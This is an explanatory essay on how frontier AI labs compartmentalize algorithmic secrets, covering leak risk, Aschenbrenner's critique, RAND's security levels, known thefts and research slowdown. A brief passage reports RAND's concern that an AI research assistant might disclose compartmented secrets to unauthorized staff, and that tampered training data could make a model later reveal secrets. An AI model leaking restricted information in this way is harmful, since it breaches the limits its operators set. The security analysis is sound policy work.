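# Need-to-know compartmentalization of algorithmic secrets in frontier AI labs

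## What did Amodei say Anthropic does, and how is it meant to protect secrets?

Frontier AI labs, the companies that train the most capable AI systems, compete partly on methods they do not publish. An algorithmic secret is an unpublished technique or know-how that makes AI systems cheaper to train or more capable, such as a change to the network's design or a training recipe that wastes less computing power. Some labs now compartmentalize secret information, so that each person knows only some of it, on a need-to-know basis, meaning that people learn a secret only if their work requires it. To "read in" someone is to give them formal access to a restricted project.

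Compartmentalization is meant to limit what any one person with authorized access can leak, whether willingly, under pressure or by accident. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave an early public account of the practice in 2023. The next year, Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI, argued that the labs leaked far too much. OpenAI has its own version of the practice, called "information tenting".

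### Secrets, weights and outputs

Labs also guard their model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Weights and secrets need different defenses, mainly because they differ in size. In *Security Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario about a race between the United States and China, Dean (2025) estimates that a thief would have to move about 2 terabytes to get a leading model's weights, but only about 1 kilobyte, a short paragraph of text, to get a damaging share of a month's secrets. Dean calls this a difference of around a million times, but on those figures it is about two billion.

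A lab can protect terabytes of data by keeping them on a few guarded servers and narrowing the connections out of the building, but this doesn't work for a secret that fits in a paragraph. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND study, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out that algorithmic secrets, which they call "algorithmic insights", are found in code, documents, messages and people's memories, and can escape through a conversation or a glimpse of a screen. They make compartmentalization the organizing principle of their insight security levels, a five-step scale that runs from stopping amateurs to stopping a top-priority state operation.

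The two assets overlap a little, since, as the RAND team note, someone who holds the weights can work out some of the methods behind them. But weights give a thief one model, while methods make every later model cheaper to build, if the thief also has the chips and the engineers. Amodei told Jordan Schneider (2025), in *ChinaTalk*, that running a stolen model is not that difficult, but that using it to develop the next one is "substantially more difficult", because its makers optimized it for their own computers.

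Rivals have two further ways to catch up, and compartments do little to stop either. The first is distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs to copy its abilities without stealing weights or methods. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) lists illicit distillation among seven kinds of abuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Distillers work from the model's answers, so limiting how many employees know the training recipe doesn't stop them. The second is independent rediscovery, in which a rival finds the same technique through its own research. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap and strong model, Amodei predicted in his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that American labs would soon match DeepSeek's savings without copying it, because their costs were already falling along the same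 path.

### The 2023 interview

In *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)*, an August 2023 episode of his podcast, Dwarkesh Patel asked how Anthropic had kept the design of its models from leaking when competitors had been less successful. Amodei would not comment on other companies, but said Anthropic has architectural innovations that make training more efficient, which it calls compute multipliers "because they're the equivalent of having more compute". He said the company tells people about a given multiplier only if they need to know about it, so very few people could leak all of the multipliers, though more could leak a single one. He described this as the standard strategy of the intelligence community "or resistance cells or whatever".

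Anthropic had introduced the measures "over the last few months". Amodei said he did not want to jinx them, and said only that a leak would now be harder. He refused to give details, saying that an adversary could use them to get around the measures. He encouraged all the other labs to adopt similar measures. He granted that leaks from competitors were "narrowly helpful to Anthropic", but said they were good for nobody in the long run.

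Patel then asked whether training secrets were like the blueprints a spy could take from the wartime atomic bomb project, or more like laboratory skill, which people pick up only by doing the work. Amodei answered that some are "like a one line equation" and others are more complicated. Anyone who has seen a one-line equation can memorize it and take it elsewhere, whereas a complicated procedure may be of little use without someone who has run it, and a lab loses that experience when a rival hires the person. Amodei thought the best approach was to limit the number of people who know a secret. In a company of 1,000 people where everyone knows every secret, he said, "I guarantee you have a leaker", and he guaranteed a spy as well. Anthropic was then much smaller, and Amodei compared it with other companies of 150 people, so the remark was about what a growing lab should expect.

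If a state made stealing Anthropic's model weights its top priority, Amodei said, "They would succeed." Anthropic's head of security liked to measure protection by the cost of a successful attack, and one of the company's goals was to make that cost higher than the cost of training a comparable model. Amodei said Anthropic had not reached that goal. He was not talking about multipliers at that point, but Dean considers secrets significantly harder to defend than weights, and if that is right, Amodei's concession applies to secrets too.

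With compartments, a thief who wants every secret must either reach one of the very few people who know them all or recruit someone in each compartment. Each extra recruit costs money and risks exposure.

### Illustration A: what one multiplier is worth

In the 2025 essay, Amodei gave sizes for compute multipliers and extended the term to include better ways of running a model on its hardware. With a twofold multiplier, a lab can spend $5 million to reach a score on coding tasks that would otherwise cost $10 million. He wrote that every frontier company regularly finds multipliers, often small ones of about 1.2, sometimes medium ones of about 2, and occasionally very large ones of about 10. He guessed that the cost of a given level of ability was falling about fourfold a year. The RAND team cites a slower rate for 2012 to 2023, a roughly threefold yearly gain in effective compute, which is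 computing power adjusted for algorithmic efficiency.

Take a lab with three multipliers, of 1.2, 1.5 and 2. If they work independently they compound:

1.2 × 1.5 × 2 = 3.6

A $100 million training run is then equivalent to a $360 million one. If a rival with the same budget learns only one of the three multipliers, its run becomes equivalent to a $120 million run with the smallest, $150 million with the middle one or $200 million with the largest. If it learns all three, it gets the full $360 million. Leaking all three to one rival is therefore worth $260 million, compared with a total of $170 million if each leaked to a different rival. A lab protects that $90 million difference by keeping the multipliers apart.

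Compartmentalization protects a lab best when the value lies in many secrets of similar size. A dozen secrets with a multiplier of 1.2 each compound to about 8.9, less than a single secret with a multiplier of 10. A lab whose advantage comes from one very large discovery gains little from compartmentalizing its other secrets.

Amodei's fourfold yearly pace also roughly indicates how long a secret is worth keeping. At that rate, a multiplier of 1.2 equals about seven weeks of the field's ordinary progress, one of 2 equals six months, and one of 10 equals about twenty months. These figures overstate what a rival would gain by stealing techniques. The gains from two techniques that reduce the same waste do not multiply, and some techniques work only in combination with a lab's other choices. The rival may also have found the technique already.

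### Illustration B: how many secrets get out

Suppose a lab has 1,000 staff and 20 secrets, and each employee has a 0.5% chance of being compromised, independently of the others. If *n* people know a secret, the chance that at least one of them gives it away is 1 − 0.995ⁿ. If all 1,000 know it, the chance is 99.3%. If only 50 people know each secret, the chance is 22%, so about 4 of the 20 secrets would leak on average.

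| Who knows what | Chance of losing a given secret | Average number lost, of 20 | Chance of losing at least one | Chance of losing all 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone knows everything | 99.3% | 19.9 | 99.3% | 99.3% |
| 50 people know each secret, and nobody knows two | 22% | 4.4 | 99.3% | close to zero |
| As above, but 10 of each 50 are the same leaders, who know all 20 | 22% | 4.4 | 98% | 4.9% |

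Compartments mainly limit how much leaks. They hardly change the chance that something leaks (fourth column), because the lab still employs about five compromised people and nearly everyone still knows something. The last row is closest to Amodei's description of a very small number of people who could leak everything. Almost all of the risk of total loss in that row comes from those ten people, so vetting them well reduces that risk more than shrinking the other groups does.

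The 0.5% is an assumption about the leading US company, taken from Dean's April 2025 forecast. Dean calls the rate roughly consistent with the share of spies among the 1,000 most important people on the Manhattan Project, and has it peak at 1% in 2026. Dean also forecasts that about 1,000 employees will have broad access to recent secrets at the start, about 2,000 through 2026, 200 during 2027 and about 100 by the end of that year. The drop depends on AI taking over much of the research, which would let a company cut off most of its staff from those secrets, and on the government stepping in after a theft of model weights.

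Dean thinks it likely that the 200 include a spy or coerced person, and the formula gives an 87% chance of this at a 1% rate. Dean forecasts that this person will lose access when the group is cut to 100. At the same 1% rate, a group of 100 would still have a 63% chance of including a compromised member, so this part of the forecast also depends on luck or much better screening.

The weakest assumption in this calculation is that compromised people are distributed at random. An intelligence service that knows which 50 people hold a secret will target them. If it raises each person's chance of being compromised from 0.5% to 5%, the chance of losing the secret rises from 22% to 92%, which removes most of the benefit of compartmentalization. This gives a lab a reason to hide who belongs to which compartment, and is perhaps part of why Amodei said so little.

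Loyal researchers can also spread a secret, for example by asking a colleague for help when they are stuck on a problem. If each of the 50 tells a different colleague outside the group, 100 people know the secret and the chance of loss rises to 39%.

Dean's 0.5% counts only people who are actively passing information to the other country, so it excludes careless employees and those who take jobs with competitors. An attacker also doesn't always need an employee. Dean suggests that paying an office cleaner $5,000 or sending one well-targeted phishing message might have been enough in 2025, and mentions workplace chat systems such as Slack as another way in. If several compartments keep their discussions on one system, a single break-in can expose all of them.

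### What Anthropic has said since

Amodei has returned to espionage several times, mostly to ask for help. At a Council on Foreign Relations event in March 2025, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, he said "there are $100 million secrets that are a few lines of code", his most quoted line on the subject. He was sure that people were trying to steal them, "and they may be succeeding". He was speaking of American companies in general and arguing for government assistance, which gave him a reason to stress the threat. But he did not exempt Anthropic, and he said this about a year and a half after describing its compartments to Patel.

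A month earlier, he had told Schneider that the largest lead the United States could hope for over China was about two years. He said keeping state actors from stealing the most powerful models for that long would be "quite challenging" but possible, with help from American counterintelligence and from AI models used for cyberdefense. He also described the security steps in Anthropic's responsible scaling policy, its published commitments on dangerous capabilities. As he described them, those steps concern theft of the models, and he did not mention compute multipliers.

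In *Dario Amodei*, his second interview with Patel, Amodei said Anthropic had 2,500 people by early 2026. That is well past the size at which he had said a leaker and a spy were guaranteed. If each employee had a 0.5% chance of being compromised, the chance that a company of that size had no compromised employees would be about 1 in 280,000. Amodei also said he speaks to the whole company for an hour every two weeks, on subjects that include the models it is building. With people you trust, he said, "you can really just be entirely unfiltered". This is compatible with strict compartments, since a chief executive can be frank about strategy and problems without revealing technical details, but it suggests that Anthropic has tried to limit its secrecy to technique.

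Anthropic removed some passages from the public version of its 2026 sabotage risk report on the model Claude Opus 4.6, partly because they were commercially sensitive or proprietary, but made them available to an internal review team and to its technical employees "more broadly". So at least some proprietary material is widely available to technical staff, though it is unclear whether any of it would count as a compute multiplier.

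Little has become public since 2023 about how the compartments work. Anthropic has not said how many multipliers it restricts, how many people know a typical one, who decides that a person needs to know, or what happens to access when someone changes teams. No outside audit of the compartments has been made public. Nor is there public evidence on whether any compute multiplier has leaked since they were set up, and the lack of reported leaks is only weak evidence that none has. Amodei told Patel in 2023 that there may be many attacks nobody hears about, "where things are stolen and then silently used", and a stolen method would be especially hard to trace because from outside it looks the same as independent rediscovery. He also complained that companies cannot trumpet their security the way they can their safety research, so labs have trouble competing on it in public.

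## Were the labs as leaky as Aschenbrenner argued, and could they keep secrets?

In June 2024, ten months after Amodei described Anthropic's compartments, Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that American labs had almost nothing of the kind. He wrote this in "Lock Down the Labs", a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, and made the same case in an interview with Patel that month.

### The argument

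Aschenbrenner argued that algorithmic secrets needed protection from foreign states years before model weights did. A stolen copy of GPT-4's weights would do China little good, he wrote, without the recipe behind it. The weights that mattered would be those of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do roughly any mental work a person can, which he thought might arrive around 2027. But the labs were already developing the methods to build it.

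Aschenbrenner estimated that if American labs kept their algorithmic methods secret, their advantage could be equivalent to having 10 to 100 times the computing power. He assumed that ordinary algorithmic progress was half an order of magnitude a year, a factor of about 3.2, and expected secrecy to put the labs years ahead. By comparison, he estimated that US export controls on chips raised Chinese labs' computing costs perhaps threefold.

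That range depends on how long a lead lasts. At his rate, a lead of *t* years gives a factor of 10^(0.5*t*), so a factor of 10 requires a two-year lead and a factor of 100 requires four years. A six-month lead gives a factor of only about 1.8.

He also thought some secrets would matter more than any amount of computing power. Labs were running out of internet text to train on, a limit he called the data wall, and he expected them to get past it with reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error. He told Patel that if China couldn't steal that method, "then they're stuck". He thought people underrated secrets because labs had published nearly everything until a couple of years earlier, so nobody had yet seen a large gap in methods.

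But Aschenbrenner wrote that thousands of people across the labs had access to the most important secrets, with basically no background checks or separation between groups. He said that labs kept material on easily hacked commercial services, that researchers talked at San Francisco parties, and that a Chinese lab could offer any of them $100 million.

Aschenbrenner still thought labs could protect their secrets. He argued that probably only dozens of people at a lab need the key implementation details of a given breakthrough, and that a lab can vet, separate and monitor that many. He thought a private company could resist ordinary economic espionage this way, but would need government help against a state's full effort. He predicted that without a change, American labs would leak key AGI breakthroughs to the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months.

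The weak point is his concession that more people need to know the "basic high-level idea". That idea alone may be worth little if the secret is a complicated training system, but anyone who knows the idea behind one of Amodei's one-line equations already has the secret, even if the lab guards the details.

### His dismissal from OpenAI

Aschenbrenner spent about a year on OpenAI's superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems more capable than people. He had previously worked for the philanthropic arm of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and he later built a hedge fund on the ideas in his essays (Fortune, 2025). In 2024, Woo and Palazzolo of The Information reported that OpenAI had fired him and a colleague for alleged leaking.

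Aschenbrenner said the leak was a brainstorming document about safety and security that he had sent to three outside researchers for comment, after removing a reference to a future computing cluster. When he pressed OpenAI to say what was confidential in it, the company pointed to a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028. He also said he had previously received a formal warning for giving board members a memo that called OpenAI's security "egregiously insufficient". He said the company told him that warning was why it was firing him rather than warning him again.

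OpenAI denied that Aschenbrenner's security concerns led to his dismissal. It also disputed his description of its security, including his account of an incident that it said it had "addressed and shared with our board before he joined the company", according to Silicon UK's *Hacker Stole OpenAI Internal Documents*. But Aschenbrenner told Patel that the incident happened a few weeks after he wrote the memo and prompted him to take the memo to the board. Either he and OpenAI meant different incidents or one of them had the order wrong.

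Aschenbrenner therefore had direct knowledge of one lab and a grievance against it. His claim of "basically no" separation cannot have been true of every lab if Amodei's 2023 account was accurate. Aschenbrenner also noted that Google DeepMind, which he thought probably had the best security, rated itself at level 0 on its own scale of 0 to 4, but that rating concerned model weights rather than algorithmic secrets.

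### Two proven losses

OpenAI was referring to an incident in early 2023, when a hacker got into its internal messaging systems and took details of its technology from a forum where employees discussed their latest work. The hacker did not reach the systems where it builds its models. *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), a New York Times article carried by The Star in Malaysia, attributes this account to two anonymous sources. Executives told staff in April 2023 but did not tell the public, because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They did not tell the FBI either, and saw no threat to national security, because they thought the hacker was acting alone and knew of no link to a foreign government.

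The breach supports Aschenbrenner's complaint about where labs kept their secrets, since the hacker learned about the technology without accessing the code. The public didn't learn of the breach for more than a year.

The best-documented theft was by Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google. Between May 2022 and April 2023 he copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to a personal account, while negotiating to become chief technology officer of one Chinese company and then founding another. He told potential investors he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. The US Department of Justice, which prosecuted him, gives these details in its announcement of the verdict, *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage and Theft of Confidential AI Technology* (2026).

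In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage, which requires intent to benefit a foreign government. In August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts but upheld the theft counts (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). Chhabria wrote that the evidence merely suggested Ding had "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government" (quoted in MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge*, 2026). He sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, a $2,500 fine and nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). Ding is appealing, and the State Department has sanctioned his business network (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned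 over US AI trade-secret theft*).

Aschenbrenner called the case "probably just the tip of the iceberg". It shows that one employee could spend about a year taking a great deal from a company with good security. The files described chips, networking hardware and the software that runs thousands of chips together, which would help someone build a data center for training AI. But they were not the kind of training secret that worried Aschenbrenner most.

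### Hiring and trade-secret law

A rival can also acquire secrets by hiring the people who know them. Aschenbrenner said he had heard from friends that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, emailed almost everyone named on Google's Gemini paper to offer them very senior jobs. American companies have recruited from each other just as aggressively. In mid-2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said Meta had offered his staff signing bonuses of $100 million, the same sum Aschenbrenner had imagined a Chinese lab offering. California, where most of these companies are based, generally voids contracts that stop an employee from joining a competitor.

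That leaves trade-secret law. Under US federal law, information counts as a trade secret only if its owner took reasonable measures to keep it secret and it has economic value because others don't know it and can't readily find it out. A lab that let thousands of people read everything might struggle to show that it took reasonable measures, so compartments also help it in court. Ding's lawyers argued that the documents he copied did not meet this definition, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026), but the jury disagreed.

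Suing the new employer is harder. In September 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI sued OpenAI, alleging that employees who left for OpenAI had taken confidential information, including source code. Judge Rita Lin dismissed one version of the case in February 2026 and the whole case in June, saying it would be "futile" to continue. She found that xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced one former engineer, Xuechen Li, to disclose secrets, or that OpenAI's engineers knew he might have done so, according to Reuters' *US judge dismisses Musk’s xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). The ruling leaves open whether any secrets reached OpenAI. A new employer can benefit from what recruits remember, and the old employer can rarely prove that anyone asked for it.

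The law also limits how far a lab can screen its staff. The Star noted that OpenAI cannot refuse to employ people because of their nationality. Researchers warned that excluding foreign talent could significantly slow American AI. OpenAI's head of security, Matt Knight, said the company needed the best minds and that this "comes with some risks".

### What RAND's experts thought an attacker could do

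Court cases cover only thefts that someone caught. To estimate what attackers could do, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts in AI research and security, ten at a San Francisco workshop in May 2025 and ten separately. The experts judged whether each way of getting at a secret was feasible for attackers at five levels of strength. The weakest was one person with some security training, a few days and up to $1,000. The strongest was a state operation with 1,000 specialists, several years and up to $1 billion. The researchers turned the yes-or-no answers into five-point scores and compared them with how well the experts thought defenses would work.

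They identified 44 attack vectors in nine categories, from software flaws and stolen credentials to suppliers and physical break-ins. Most came from RAND's earlier study of how to secure model weights. Six were new, mainly because people can tell or show each other a secret. These include surveillance, former employees and coaxing information out of staff in conversation.

Workshop participants consistently named human sources as their top concern, including employees who accidentally give something away at a conference or party. Several routes looked feasible even for the weakest attacker, including exposed credentials, badly configured systems, deception of staff, former employees and compromised software suppliers. The RAND team attributed these mainly to defenders' mistakes, which is close to what Aschenbrenner had written a year earlier. But the scores reflect what 20 people believed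 an attacker could do and don't measure how often it has happened.

The team also warn of a newer problem inside the labs, that a coding assistant or research agent with broad access to a company's code might reveal compartmentalized information to an employee without permission to see it. If 50 people know a secret but 1,000 can question an assistant with access to it, the compartment may in effect include closer to 1,000 people. Compartments therefore have to restrict AI tools as well as staff, and this matters more as those tools do more of the research. The team separately worry that an attacker could tamper with training data so that a model later reveals secrets. Security staff at frontier companies had raised both concerns.

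### Would a rival need to steal anything?

Patel's main objection was that important methods may not stay secret even if nobody steals them. He asked why Chinese researchers would fail to find the next big idea if it fits on the back of a napkin, and what a thief could copy if it depends on the intuition of a researcher like OpenAI's Alec Radford. Aschenbrenner replied that a breakthrough has layers: a basic approach that is quick to explain, the many details that make it work, and the underlying engineering skill, which he thought China would acquire on its own. When Patel asked why China could manage the engineering but not the reinforcement learning, Aschenbrenner said "I don't know" and turned to the history of the atomic bomb.

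Patel countered that several people had invented the light bulb at around the same time, and he expected AI labs to converge in the same way, with little gap between them. Aschenbrenner thought that locked-down American labs would have a two-year lead, and that even a six-month lead would matter once AI was speeding up research.

Reinforcement learning soon tested whether a lab could keep a secret. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that had learned through reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering, and kept the training method secret. About four months later, in January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, and published how it had trained it. At the rate of algorithmic progress Aschenbrenner estimated, a four-month lead is worth a factor of about 1.5 in efficiency.

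OpenAI said that month that it had evidence of DeepSeek distilling its models. If so, DeepSeek copied some of their abilities, but o1's reasoning was hard to copy because OpenAI had hidden the full version from users. The RAND team count "distillation from reasoning models" among the innovations behind DeepSeek's success, but in DeepSeek's papers this includes training other models on the outputs of its own R1, which is an ordinary technique and not evidence for OpenAI's accusation. They also class the concept of a reasoning model among the ideas that outsiders can easily notice and reverse-engineer. Once OpenAI had shown that the approach worked, competitors knew which approach to pursue.

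One case doesn't show how long leads last in general. The RAND team say some innovations give an advantage for only weeks, while others might give one for years. A subtle training trick that leaves no trace in a model's behavior should give a longer lead than a visible new ability, so restricting access makes most sense for such tricks.

Anyone using a stolen training recipe also needs enough computing power, data and engineers, the RAND team writes, though a thief without them could sell it. Patel added that export controls leave China with different chips, so its engineers would have to adapt stolen code. These obstacles would not have stopped DeepSeek. Its published figure of $5.6 million covered only the computing for one final training run, and analysts cited by the RAND team put its total hardware spending at well over $500 million.

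Some people at the labs saw less danger than Aschenbrenner did. In June 2024 Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, said it probably wouldn't be hugely harmful to society if someone else owned the company's latest technology, and called the longer-term risk "really speculative". She was talking about the models of the time, whereas Aschenbrenner worried about methods that would carry over to later models.

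### The prediction after its deadline

Aschenbrenner's window of 12 to 24 months ended in June 2026. No public case proves that a key training method leaked from an American lab to the Chinese government in that time. Ding's copying and the OpenAI breach both happened before Aschenbrenner wrote, and neither led to a finding that a secret reached the Chinese government. Claims that China already had everything were guesses. Aschenbrenner quoted the investor Marc Andreessen, who said he assumed that China was getting "nightly downloads" of American AI research.

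Proof could still emerge, since thefts come to light slowly. Prosecutors indicted Ding 22 months after he began copying files. At that pace, a theft that began in June 2026 would lead to an indictment in about April 2028, though a careful spy might never be charged.

Aschenbrenner had said China would be stuck without the new method, but the Chinese company DeepSeek had a version of it in R1 seven months after he published. DeepSeek may have stolen it, which would mean the labs were as leaky as he said. It seems more likely that DeepSeek found it independently, given how visible the idea was, and in that case he overestimated how long secrecy alone could hold China back. His description of weak security in 2024 has held up better than his forecast.

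### The bomb and the trading firms

One of Aschenbrenner's two precedents for successful secrecy came from 1940, when the physicist Enrico Fermi found that graphite could serve in a nuclear reactor. Fermi reluctantly agreed not to publish after his colleague Leo Szilard pleaded for secrecy. Early in 1941 Walther Bothe, in Heidelberg, wrongly measured graphite as unsuitable. Aschenbrenner wrote that the Germans, with no published result to correct Bothe's error, turned to heavy water, "a decisive wrong path" that doomed their project.

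Historians disagree about whether it was decisive. The physicist Hans Bethe also gave Bothe's error great weight. But Mark Walker, a historian of the German project, has argued that German army officials learned from another physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, that sufficiently pure graphite would work, and rejected it as too expensive to purify. The army also concluded in 1942 that a bomb would come too late to affect the war, and Germany never built an industrial program like the American one. On Walker's account, Fermi withheld something the Germans found out for themselves, which makes the episode a better example of independent rediscovery than of successful secrecy.

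His other precedent was quantitative trading firms, "the Jane Streets of the world". People in the business had told him that an hour's conversation with a competitor could wipe out their firm's advantage, yet such advantages often last for years. Two months before he published, Jane Street had sued a rival, Millennium Management, and two traders who had left to work there, alleging that the traders had taken a highly valuable strategy. Court proceedings revealed that the strategy involved Indian options and had earned about $1 billion in 2023. The defendants denied wrongdoing, and the parties settled in December 2024, so no court decided whether the traders had stolen anything.

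The suit doesn't refute him, since a firm can keep most of its secrets for years and still lose one. But trading firms can notice a leak more easily than AI labs can. When a competitor copies a trading strategy, the two firms compete for the same trades and the first firm's profits fall, as Jane Street said its profits had. A lab whose training method leaks can keep using it as before, and may see no sign of the leak until a rival releases a better model than expected.

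## How much does compartmentalization slow research?

No lab has published a measurement of how much its compartments slow its research. The evidence comes from staff complaints, experts' judgments and older secret projects. It suggests that the slowdown is small when secrecy is informal and large when a lab tries to keep its secrets from a determined state.

### How need-to-know slows work

Researchers who can't see another team's results may repeat its experiments. They are most likely to repeat the failed ones, because successful techniques go into the next model, while failed ones are recorded only in documents that people outside the team can't open.

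Compartments also keep researchers from testing techniques together. Twenty secrets make 190 pairs, but in the tightest arrangement in Illustration B, no researcher knows more than one secret, so none can propose testing a pair. A few leaders who know all 20 could, but they have little time for experiments. Some techniques will also work badly together, and the people who assemble the final training run must then find the cause with help from inventors who each understand only one part.

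Compartmentalization lets errors last longer because fewer people can check the work. New staff would normally learn by reading old code and discussions, but they must instead ask for access, often without knowing what to ask for. Some researchers dislike working this way enough to leave.

### RAND's five levels

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list what a lab would have to restrict at each of their five insight security levels. Each level includes all the restrictions of the levels below it.

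Level 1 is ordinary computer security, such as software that monitors laptops for intrusions. Any employee can still read any research, so it doesn't hinder collaboration. At level 2, teams share sensitive research only with people who need it. The lab also limits access to files by role, bans sending secrets over insecure channels and follows a set procedure when staff leave. The RAND team thinks both levels impose little burden, though it calls level 2 a meaningful departure from the open culture of many organizations.

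The RAND team expects the constraints to become noticeable at level 3. Each compartment has a codeword, its own nondisclosure agreement and a software-enforced access list. The lab screens new hires, monitors staff for unusual behavior, bans personal devices from research and controls copying and screenshots. The team compares these measures to what security-conscious defense contractors already do.

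At Level 4, staff must report certain relationships, submit publications for review, follow strict rules on foreign travel and work remotely only from approved places. Opening the most sensitive secrets takes two people, and work on secrets runs on machines cut off from the internet. The lab bans AI coding assistants that run on outside servers, but this ban would hurt a frontier lab less than other companies because a frontier lab can run its own assistants. The lab also plants false details in some documents to trace leaks, and these could mislead a researcher who relies on them.

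At level 5, people may work on the most valuable secrets only in isolated, shielded facilities, and may have to live on site. They need government clearance or something like it, which could exclude foreign nationals. Nobody may belong to two of the top compartments at once, and anyone who transfers may have to wait out a cooling-off period. The rules allow no exceptions, even when a system is down. The RAND team calls separating compartments "particularly challenging" for AI, because researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas.

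The RAND team illustrates the effect on daily work with a hypothetical Dr. Chen, who helps choose a company's training data. She needs to know how the efficiency of another team's secret training recipe depends on the data.

| Level | How Dr. Chen gets her answer |
|---|---|
| No safeguards | A colleague pastes the whole recipe into a Slack channel that dozens of people can read |
| 1 | She opens the other team's files and reads the whole recipe |
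| 2 | Her manager asks the other team's leader, who sends a summary |
| 3 | The compartment's owner approves a summary that leaves out the methods, and the transfer sets off an alert because it is the first between the two teams |
| 4 | Two people approve the summary, her copy carries a hidden mark that would identify her if it leaked, and software restricts any document she bases on it |
| 5 | She doesn't know who works on the recipe, so administrators pass on her question; two researchers write the summary, a security officer reviews it, and two people oversee its transfer by hand |

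At level 2 and above, Dr. Chen gets an answer to the question she asked, but she can't browse the recipe and notice something she hadn't thought to ask about. At level 5, each follow-up question would presumably have to go through the whole procedure again.

RAND's experts largely agreed on security levels 1 and 2 and on the need for compartments. They disagreed about physical measures such as soundproofing and shielded rooms, which most intelligence experts thought essential and some ordinary cybersecurity experts thought unnecessary or poor value. Measures that would slow research were "highly controversial". Few experts denied that these measures would slow research or that they were needed, and the argument was mainly about when the protection justified the slowdown. The RAND team did not quantify the slowdown at any level. Only one of their 20 participants was an expert in AI research,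 so the panel knew more about attackers than about how much the measures would hinder researchers.

### OpenAI's tents

OpenAI's "information tenting", which the Financial Times described in July 2025, resembles level 3 but includes some measures from level 4, such as fingerprint scanners and offline computers. OpenAI began tightening security in summer 2024 and sped up after DeepSeek's release in January 2025, according to McKay's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown*, which summarizes the newspaper's report. While OpenAI was developing o1, codenamed Strawberry, only staff cleared for the project could discuss it in shared offices. OpenAI said the changes were part of a broader investment in security and not a response to any one incident, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security to prevent rivals from copying*.

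The tents separated code and data as well as conversations. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) quotes one person who told the newspaper that "you either had everything or nothing". The same person said that OpenAI later loosened the system and that "more people are being read in on the things they need to be", without learning about other things.

Putting a whole project in a single compartment is bad for both research and security, because someone who needs one fact either goes without it or learns everything in the compartment. Smaller compartments fix this, but someone has to decide who gets access to each one and keep the access lists up to date.

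SiliconANGLE reported that OpenAI's tenting made work across teams harder and slowed development, and City AM's *OpenAI’s security crackdown signals new AI battle* mentioned frustrated teams, but neither said how much development slowed. Both drew on the same Financial Times report, so they aren't independent evidence. Tenting didn't stop OpenAI from releasing a reasoning model before DeepSeek, though o1 might have come sooner without tenting.

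OpenAI's compartmentalization seems to have had large gaps. Five people familiar with the company's practices said that anyone with access to its code could see details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work, because OpenAI kept most of its code in one shared repository, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026). Engineers like shared repositories because they can easily reuse and fix each other's code, so dividing one up makes their work harder. OpenAI replied that it had restricted access to sensitive work and holds much of its most sensitive work in separate, tightly controlled repositories.

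In August 2026 Thibault Sottiaux, a senior OpenAI executive, moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to work on improving security infrastructure, AsiaOne reported, citing one source. This is one of the few public figures on the burden of security at a lab, but it covers security in general and measures engineers' time rather than any slowdown in research.

A lab can also lose staff when it enforces the rules. In October 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three researchers for breaking its policies on sensitive information (Riley, 2026, *OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers accused of sharing confidential material*).

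Google DeepMind's limits on publishing are a partial comparison. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that DeepMind had begun to hold back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months, and that stricter review had contributed to some departures. Researchers build their careers on published work, so secrecy hurts them even if it doesn't slow their projects. But these rules restricted what DeepMind told the world, so they provide little evidence about the effect of keeping secrets from colleagues.

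### The Manhattan Project

General Leslie Groves, who ran the American atomic bomb project in the Second World War, thought compartmentalization made research faster. In his 1962 memoir he wrote that each man should know what he needed for his job "and nothing else", and claimed that this rule greatly improved efficiency by making people "stick to their knitting". He had a point, since people who can't follow other interesting projects have more time for their own.

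J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the project's laboratory at Los Alamos, wanted its scientists to talk freely, and largely got his way. He held regular colloquia where the scientific staff heard about problems from across the laboratory. Groves tolerated this partly because Los Alamos was remote and the army controlled access. The project therefore had strict compartments between sites and much looser ones within its main laboratory. Even so, Edward Condon, the laboratory's associate director, resigned in 1943 after about six weeks and wrote to Oppenheimer that he found the concern with security "morbidly depressing".

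Richard Feynman, then a young physicist at Los Alamos, later told two stories about problems that compartmentalization had caused. In the first, his colleague Emilio Segrè visited the uranium plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and found workers handling enriched uranium dissolved in water. He was there only because Los Alamos had insisted on sending someone to inspect the plant. Water slows neutrons, so much less uranium is needed to start a chain reaction. The workers didn't know this because the army had not told them what the material was for. Feynman went to explain the danger, and the engineers changed their designs.

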